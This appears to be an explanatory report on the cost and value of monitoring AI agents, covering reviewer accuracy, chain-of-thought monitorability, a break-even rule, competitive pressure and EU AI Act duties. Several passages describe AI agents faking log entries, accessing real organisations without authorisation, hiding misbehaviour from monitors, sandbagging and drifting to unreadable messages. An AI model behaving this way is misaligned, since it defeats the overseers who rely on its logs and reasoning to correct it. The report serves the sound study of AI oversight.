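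In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested people on much longer logs. A researcher carried out 10 projects honestly and produced another 12 versions with deliberately misleading conclusions. Then 25 reviewers completed 104 reviews, with 90 minutes for each. They knew that about half the projects were misleading. They could read the full record, rerun the code, use AI agents and consult two AI-written audits.

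The reviewers estimated the probability that each project was misleading. In random pairs of reviews, one of a misleading project and one of an honest project, the misleading project received the higher probability 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference could be due to chance. Reviewers fully identified only 17% of the planted flaws they could have found.

If the reviewers had raised an alarm whenever they put the probability at 50% or more, they would have flagged 55% of the misleading projects and 35% of the honest ones. In the earlier formula, an alarm from such a reviewer multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, compared with 95 for the invented monitor. If reviewers this accurate judged the 28 or 29 alarms left after two independent checks, the share of real alarms would rise from 30% to 40%, but the reviewers would dismiss almost half of the bad logs that the checks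 had caught. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary monitoring, because the flaws in the misleading projects were designed to escape notice and many real problems are more obvious.

### Do training and AI assistance help?

In that experiment, Shenoy and colleagues told reviewers the correct answer after each project, but later reviews were no better than earlier ones. Reviewers who reported more experience with machine learning or AI safety didn't clearly do better either. Few people completed many reviews and only 15 answered the questions about experience, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit from practice or experience. The researchers think people with more experience of AI safety research might do significantly better.

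Using several reviewers was more promising. Three people working separately for half an hour each identified 39% of the most important flaws between them, while one person working for 90 minutes identified 25%. These scores include partial credit for incomplete answers. They also assume that somebody can tell which of the reviewers' suggestions are right, and a company would have to pay for that work too.

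The evidence on AI assistance is mixed. OpenAI's contractors wrote more thorough code reviews with CriticGPT's help, but also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Nearly everyone in the study by Shenoy and colleagues used AI agents. The study had no unassisted group, so it can't show whether the agents helped, but it does show that AI assistance was not enough.

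### Changing a decision or reviewing it later

Johann Laux, a legal scholar, divides overseers into two kinds by when they act. A first-degree overseer can change the initial decision, like a doctor who chooses whether to follow a system's suggested diagnosis. A second-degree overseer steps in only afterwards, for example by checking logs, and can correct or reverse what the system has done.

A programmer who decides whether to merge an agent's code is a first-degree overseer, while a safety team member who reads the agent's log the next morning is a second-degree overseer. These roles broadly correspond to blocking and after-the-fact review, with the same trade-off between delay and prevention.

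Laux points out that both kinds of overseer may lack the necessary competence or have the wrong incentives. Programmers judged by how many pull requests they merge, for instance, have little reason to spend an hour examining one. He therefore recommends designing oversight roles on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. His principles include requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting their time in the role and having several people decide together.

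### Losing the skill to oversee

People learn to judge work largely by doing it, and companies use agents so that people don't have to do it. In the World Economic Forum article's example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them may lose the ability to notice a missing clause. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising a system weakens the abilities that supervision requires. People then have the least practice with rare and difficult cases, where their judgement matters most.

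The argument is plausible, but neither source measures how quickly people who review AI logs lose skill. Some may gain skill, because reading many logs is also practice. The risk is probably greatest for reviewers who see only the few messages a monitor flags and no longer know what an ordinary run looks like.

The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without the AI system, just as pilots sometimes have to fly without autopilot. For log reviewers, this could mean reading some complete logs without seeing the monitor's verdict. If the company chose these logs at random, the reviews would also help it estimate how much the monitor had missed.

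### When the monitor and the reviewer fail together

A human reviewer isn't an independent check if they rely on the same evidence as the monitor. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had learned to fake entries in their logs, which could mislead a human reader as easily as an AI one. A reviewer who reads only the monitor's summary also inherits the monitor's mistakes. METR's team faced this risk with the AI-written reports on that attack.

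*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes two reasons why people miss mistakes in a log. A tired or careless reviewer may overlook an error that another reviewer would catch. More review helps in that case, but not when no reviewer understands the system well enough to recognise the error. For example, ten programmers who don't know that a certain command sends data to an outside server will all approve it.

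Companies can make the checks less dependent on each other by having reviewers record a judgement before they see the monitor's. They can also give reviewers evidence that doesn't come from the agent's log, such as the state of the files or the kind of network traffic that first alerted AISI to its incident in July.

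## How can a developer decide whether the cost is worth paying?

A developer can compare the cost of an inspection with the loss it is likely to prevent. The calculation is easy, but the result can change a thousandfold depending on the developer's guesses about how often agents seriously misbehave and how much damage they do. Average losses are also a poor guide to irreversible disasters. Even a developer who finds that inspection is worth its cost may abandon it to keep up with a competitor.

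### A break-even rule

Suppose a company is considering a check that costs *C* for each run of an agent. On average, the check saves more than it costs if

*C* < *p* × *d* × *L*

Here *p* is the chance that a run contains serious misbehaviour, *d* is how much the check raises the chance of stopping it in time, and *L* is the loss the company avoids by stopping it. If 1 in 10,000 runs contains serious misbehaviour, the check raises the chance of stopping it from 50% to 80%, and each incident would cost $10 million, the company should be willing to pay up to

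0.0001 × 0.3 × $10,000,000 = $300 per run

*C* has to include lost ability, delay and reviewers' time as well as computing. Suppose a monitor uses $2 of computing per run and wrongly flags 5% of runs, and each false alarm takes $20 of a reviewer's time to clear. The company also has to use a more readable model that completes 3 percentage points fewer tasks, and each completed task is worth $50. If the delay costs nothing, the full cost per run is $2 for computing, $1 for review and $1.50 for lost tasks, or $4.50 in total.

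False alarms can be much less of a burden than this. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that even a monitor with a high false positive rate can be useful if the agent can easily try a different action.

### Which estimate matters most?

The table changes one number at a time and keeps the other two as they were in the $300 example. The ranges are invented.

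| Estimate that changes | Low value | High value | Break-even cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious misbehaviour (*p*) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $3 to $3,000 |
| Added chance of stopping it (*d*) | 0.05 | 0.6 | $50 to $600 |
| Loss avoided (*L*) | $100,000 | $1 billion | $3 to $30,000 |

Because the rule multiplies the three numbers, the one with the widest range affects the result most. Here that is the loss, followed by the chance of misbehaviour. The value of the check ranges from half a cent per run, with all three at their low values, to $600,000 per run, with all three at their high values.

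Real evidence doesn't narrow down the chance of misbehaviour much. Anthropic found unauthorised access to real organisations in 6 of 141,006 runs, while AISI found actions outside the limits of its test in 10 of 122. Both reviews covered cybersecurity tests, but the rates differ by a factor of almost 2,000, partly because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. With the other numbers unchanged, Anthropic's rate gives a break-even cost of about $128 and AISI's gives about $246,000.

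A company can check its guesses against its own history. The example assumes that, before any safeguards, each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss, which averages $1,000 per run. At 1,000 runs a day, a company would on average face an incident every ten days and lose $365 million a year. If it has run at that rate for a year with few safeguards and had no such incident, at least one of its guesses is probably too high, unless the misbehaviour went unnoticed.

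The added chance of stopping misbehaviour is easier to measure, by planting bad runs, but it depends on what other checks are already in place. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. With the example's other numbers, human approval would be worth up to $136 per run if there were no other check. On top of Anthropic's automatic check, people stopped only six more commands out of 1,053, so their approval would be worth about $5.70 per run. A person who spends 17 minutes approving prompts costs more than that at any wage above about $20 an hour.

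Tests with planted failures can also overstate the benefit. Korbak and colleagues note that most of the risk may come from attackers or misaligned agents that try to evade the monitor. A check that catches 80% of careless mistakes may catch a much smaller share of deliberate misbehavior.

A company shouldn't use one average for all its agents. If an agent works in a sandbox and could do at most $10,000 of damage, the break-even cost falls to 30 cents, so the $4.50 check isn't worth paying for. The same check is easily worth its cost for an agent that can change the customer database.

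### What the rule leaves out

The average loss is a reasonable guide when a company can absorb such losses repeatedly, but not when a single failure could end the company or kill many people. Suppose each run has a one-in-a-million chance of causing such a disaster, and the company does a million runs. Without any check, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. A check that stops 30% of disasters lowers this only to 50%, and one that stops 90% lowers it to about 10%. To bring the chance below 1%, the check would have to stop 99% of them. If no check is that good, the company has to restrict what the agent can reach or not run it at all.

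The company's loss may also be much smaller than the total harm. A company worth $2 billion can't pay for $50 billion of damage. If each run has a one-in-a-million chance of causing that much damage, and a check would prevent 30% of such disasters, the check is worth $600 per run to the company but $15,000 to society. A company that counts only its own losses would therefore inspect too little.

Inspection can also be valuable when it prevents no immediate loss. If one log in 5,000 reveals a broken test or a badly worded instruction, and fixing it saves $50,000, then reading each log is worth an extra $10 on average. Written reasoning may also reveal a model's bad goals before the model acts on them, according to Korbak and colleagues. Such discoveries are probably most valuable when a model is new, because the developer then knows least about how it behaves.

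But Korbak and colleagues warn that an inspection that finds nothing can create a false sense of safety. A developer who trusts harmless-looking reasoning too much might give the agent more access, which would increase the damage it could do.

A weaker system can also harm people whose losses don't appear in the company's accounts. If a readable medical model's rate of missed diagnoses is one percentage point higher than an unreadable model's, it will miss 1,000 more diagnoses among 100,000 sick patients. The developer has to weigh the harm to those patients against the harm that inspection would prevent, and $50 per completed task is a poor measure of either.

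### Weighing monitorability against other goals

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to consider monitorability when they decide how to train a model and whether to release it. They want these decisions to take account of how monitorable the model is, how well the monitors work and how likely the model is to misbehave. They give three examples of how this might affect a decision:

- A developer considering a new architecture without monitorable reasoning could decide whether to go ahead, and explain its decision in the system card if it releases the model.
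- If monitorability falls during training, the developer could use a version of the model saved earlier.
- If rewarding good reasoning steps greatly improved a model's alignment and made it only slightly harder to monitor, the developer could decide to accept the loss.

The paper recommends weighing capability against monitorability but doesn't specify how much capability to give up or how much monitorability a given use requires. Two developers could therefore follow its advice and reach opposite decisions.

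The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) makes similar recommendations to the industry. For example, it says a developer might reject a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its chain of thought much harder to read. The brief gives less help with the more difficult case of a change that would make a model much better at medicine or programming but its reasoning slightly harder to follow.

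The Forum's main recommendations are that, all else equal, developers should avoid training chains of thought to "look nice" and should prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long problems. But all else is rarely equal, because developers usually consider a new architecture for some advantage it offers. The Forum acknowledges that other considerations may outweigh its arguments, and that training the reasoning directly could be right even if it reduces monitorability.

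### Spending the effort on alignment or activations instead

Developers could spend the same money and research time on making models behave better. In the rule, this lowers the chance of misbehaviour instead of raising the chance of stopping it. If training halves the rate of misbehaviour, the value of the check in the first example falls from $300 to $150 per run.

Korbak and colleagues take this argument seriously. They think it plausible, though far from clear, that training the reasoning itself could make models substantially better aligned, and they warn that a firm promise to preserve today's chains of thought could rule out such training. But it is hard to tell whether the training has worked. In the invented example below, an incident again costs $10 million.

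| | Runs with serious misbehaviour | Share the monitor stops | Average remaining loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 1 in 10,000 | 30% | $700 |
| The training improves behaviour | 1 in 50,000 | 25% | $150 |
| The model only learns to hide misbehaviour | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | $950 |

After the training, the monitor catches five bad runs in every million, down from 30, whether the model has improved or learned to hide, so the developer can't tell from the alarms which has happened. On these numbers, the training reduces the average loss if the chance that the model only learns to hide is below about 69%. To estimate that chance, the developer needs a way to measure cheating without the monitor, as Baker and colleagues had.

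Other researchers would put more effort into reading activations. Chain-of-thought monitoring can miss a plan that a model leaves out of its written reasoning, but the model still has to compute that plan somewhere. Korbak and colleagues say that many risks would be much easier to address if people could interpret agents, citing a 2025 essay on the urgency of interpretability by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But they think researchers will need further breakthroughs to build reliable tools for overseeing agents this way. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that these methods could eventually replace or outperform chain-of-thought monitoring but haven't yet done so. Until they do, it prefers architectures that need written reasoning.

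The choice therefore depends partly on timing. Written reasoning already helps monitors but is becoming less informative, while activation research may take years to become useful. Reid and colleagues point out that training models to be more capable could undermine today's oversight before developers have anything to replace it. They note that, according to Anthropic's system card, Claude Fable 5 tended towards illegible reasoning after being optimised for performance. Korbak and colleagues recommend investing in chain-of-thought monitoring only as an addition to other safety research.

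### Why competing developers may give up scrutability

A developer may want to keep its models open to inspection but fear losing customers to a competitor that doesn't. Suppose two developers, A and B, each earn 10 units of money if both keep their models scrutable. A developer that drops scrutability gets a more capable model and takes 4 from the other. Each developer that drops it also raises the risk of an accident that would damage trust in the whole industry, and this added risk costs each company 3. The table gives A's result first and B's second.

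| | B keeps scrutability | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps scrutability | 10, 10 | 3, 11 |
| A drops it | 11, 3 | 4, 4 |

If B keeps scrutability, A earns 11 by dropping it and 10 by keeping it. If B drops it, A earns 4 by dropping it too and 3 by keeping it. Dropping it is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop it and earn 4 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had kept it.

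The outcome can be different if falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. Suppose a developer that drops scrutability alone gains only 2, while its competitor still loses 4. Dropping it alone then earns 9 instead of 11, so each developer would keep its models scrutable if it were confident the other would too. But if A suspects that B has secretly switched to an unreadable design, A does better by switching too. Reliable information about competitors could be enough to prevent the race here.

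In the original table, each developer gains by dropping scrutability even if it knows the other has kept it, so information alone would not persuade either to keep it. With a penalty of 2 for dropping it, A would earn 9 instead of 11 if it alone dropped scrutability, and 2 instead of 4 if both did. A would then do better by keeping it, whether or not the other developer kept it. The penalty could be a fine, legal liability for accidents or the loss of customers who insist on inspection.

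The problem is smaller than these tables suggest if scrutability puts a developer at little disadvantage or improves the product, for example because logs reveal faults that the developer can fix. It is larger if there are more than two competitors, because one developer that drops scrutability puts pressure on all the others to do the same.

Reid and colleagues describe a related problem, in which agents from different organisations may gradually replace ordinary language with compressed messages that are more efficient but unreadable to people. On the open internet, no one is responsible for preventing this. An organisation can require its own agents to attach a readable justification to their output, but the justification may not match the agents' actual reasoning. Reid and colleagues say that solving such problems will take shared standards, funding or someone to bring the parties together,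 which no single company can provide.

### Independently verified reports on architecture

On 10 September 2026, a week after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Redwood Research suggested that AI companies regularly report how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. These reports would let outsiders find out whether companies are moving towards less readable designs. The main measure in Redwood's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would be opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computing steps between pieces of readable text.

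The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. Covering prototypes matters because a company can abandon an unreadable design more easily early in research than after building a product on it. To make the numbers comparable, a company could give each model's depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated in the same way.

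An outside organisation would verify the reports, but it might not need to see the secret designs. Redwood Research thinks interviews with employees could be enough, together with a way for employees to tell the organisation if a report is false.

Companies could also compare how much a new design improves a model's performance with and without written reasoning. Suppose the two scores have usually risen together, but a new design raises the score with written reasoning by 2 points and the score without it by 10. That would suggest the design mainly improves reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

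Redwood Research also wants companies to publish evidence of how monitorable their models are and let outside experts see the full results and run their own experiments. In one test, researchers would give a model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, then check whether it could complete the secret one without alerting a monitor. They would start with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then improve the instruction, and finally train the model to evade the monitor. Training also helps counter sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability.

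Finally, each company would publish a policy explaining which designs it considers risky, what evidence would show that such a design is safe to monitor, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Ideally, the company would also disclose roughly how much of its research goes into risky designs.

The proposal would help most if developers were willing to keep their models readable as long as they could trust their competitors to do the same. It sets no limit on opaque serial depth, so a company could report a large increase and carry on without penalty, but outsiders would know about the increase and could press for a change. Redwood Research also warns that agents could communicate by sharing parts of their stored internal computations, which might be hard to monitor but add little to the measured depth. Companies would also have to reveal some intellectual property, which Redwood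 Research considers justified by the public interest.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets a legal minimum for systems classified as high-risk, so a developer can't drop all inspection of them even if a cost calculation favours doing so. According to the National Law Review, high-risk systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law distinguishes providers, which develop a system or have it developed, from deployers, which use it.

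| Article of the AI Act | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Design the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

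In the European Commission's online text, Article 12 requires logs to cover events that help people identify risks, recognise substantial changes to the system and monitor its operation. Article 19 allows other laws, particularly those on personal data, to change the six-month minimum, and the same applies to deployers.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires deployers to give these people the necessary training, authority and support. A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

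The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

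None of the four articles specifies how much accuracy a developer should give up to make a system easier to oversee, or how long a check may delay it. Oversight only has to be "commensurate with the risks", the system's autonomy and the context in which people use it. A company could therefore argue for reviewing actions either before or after they happen. The law is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

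The AI Act also gives no specific guidance on which data to log, according to *Record keeping*, a guide to these duties. Article 12 doesn't mention a model's written reasoning, so a company might conclude that it needs to store only an agent's actions and their results. The minimum storage period of six months could also be too short. Anthropic took until August to find an incident from January, and a company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had the records of it.
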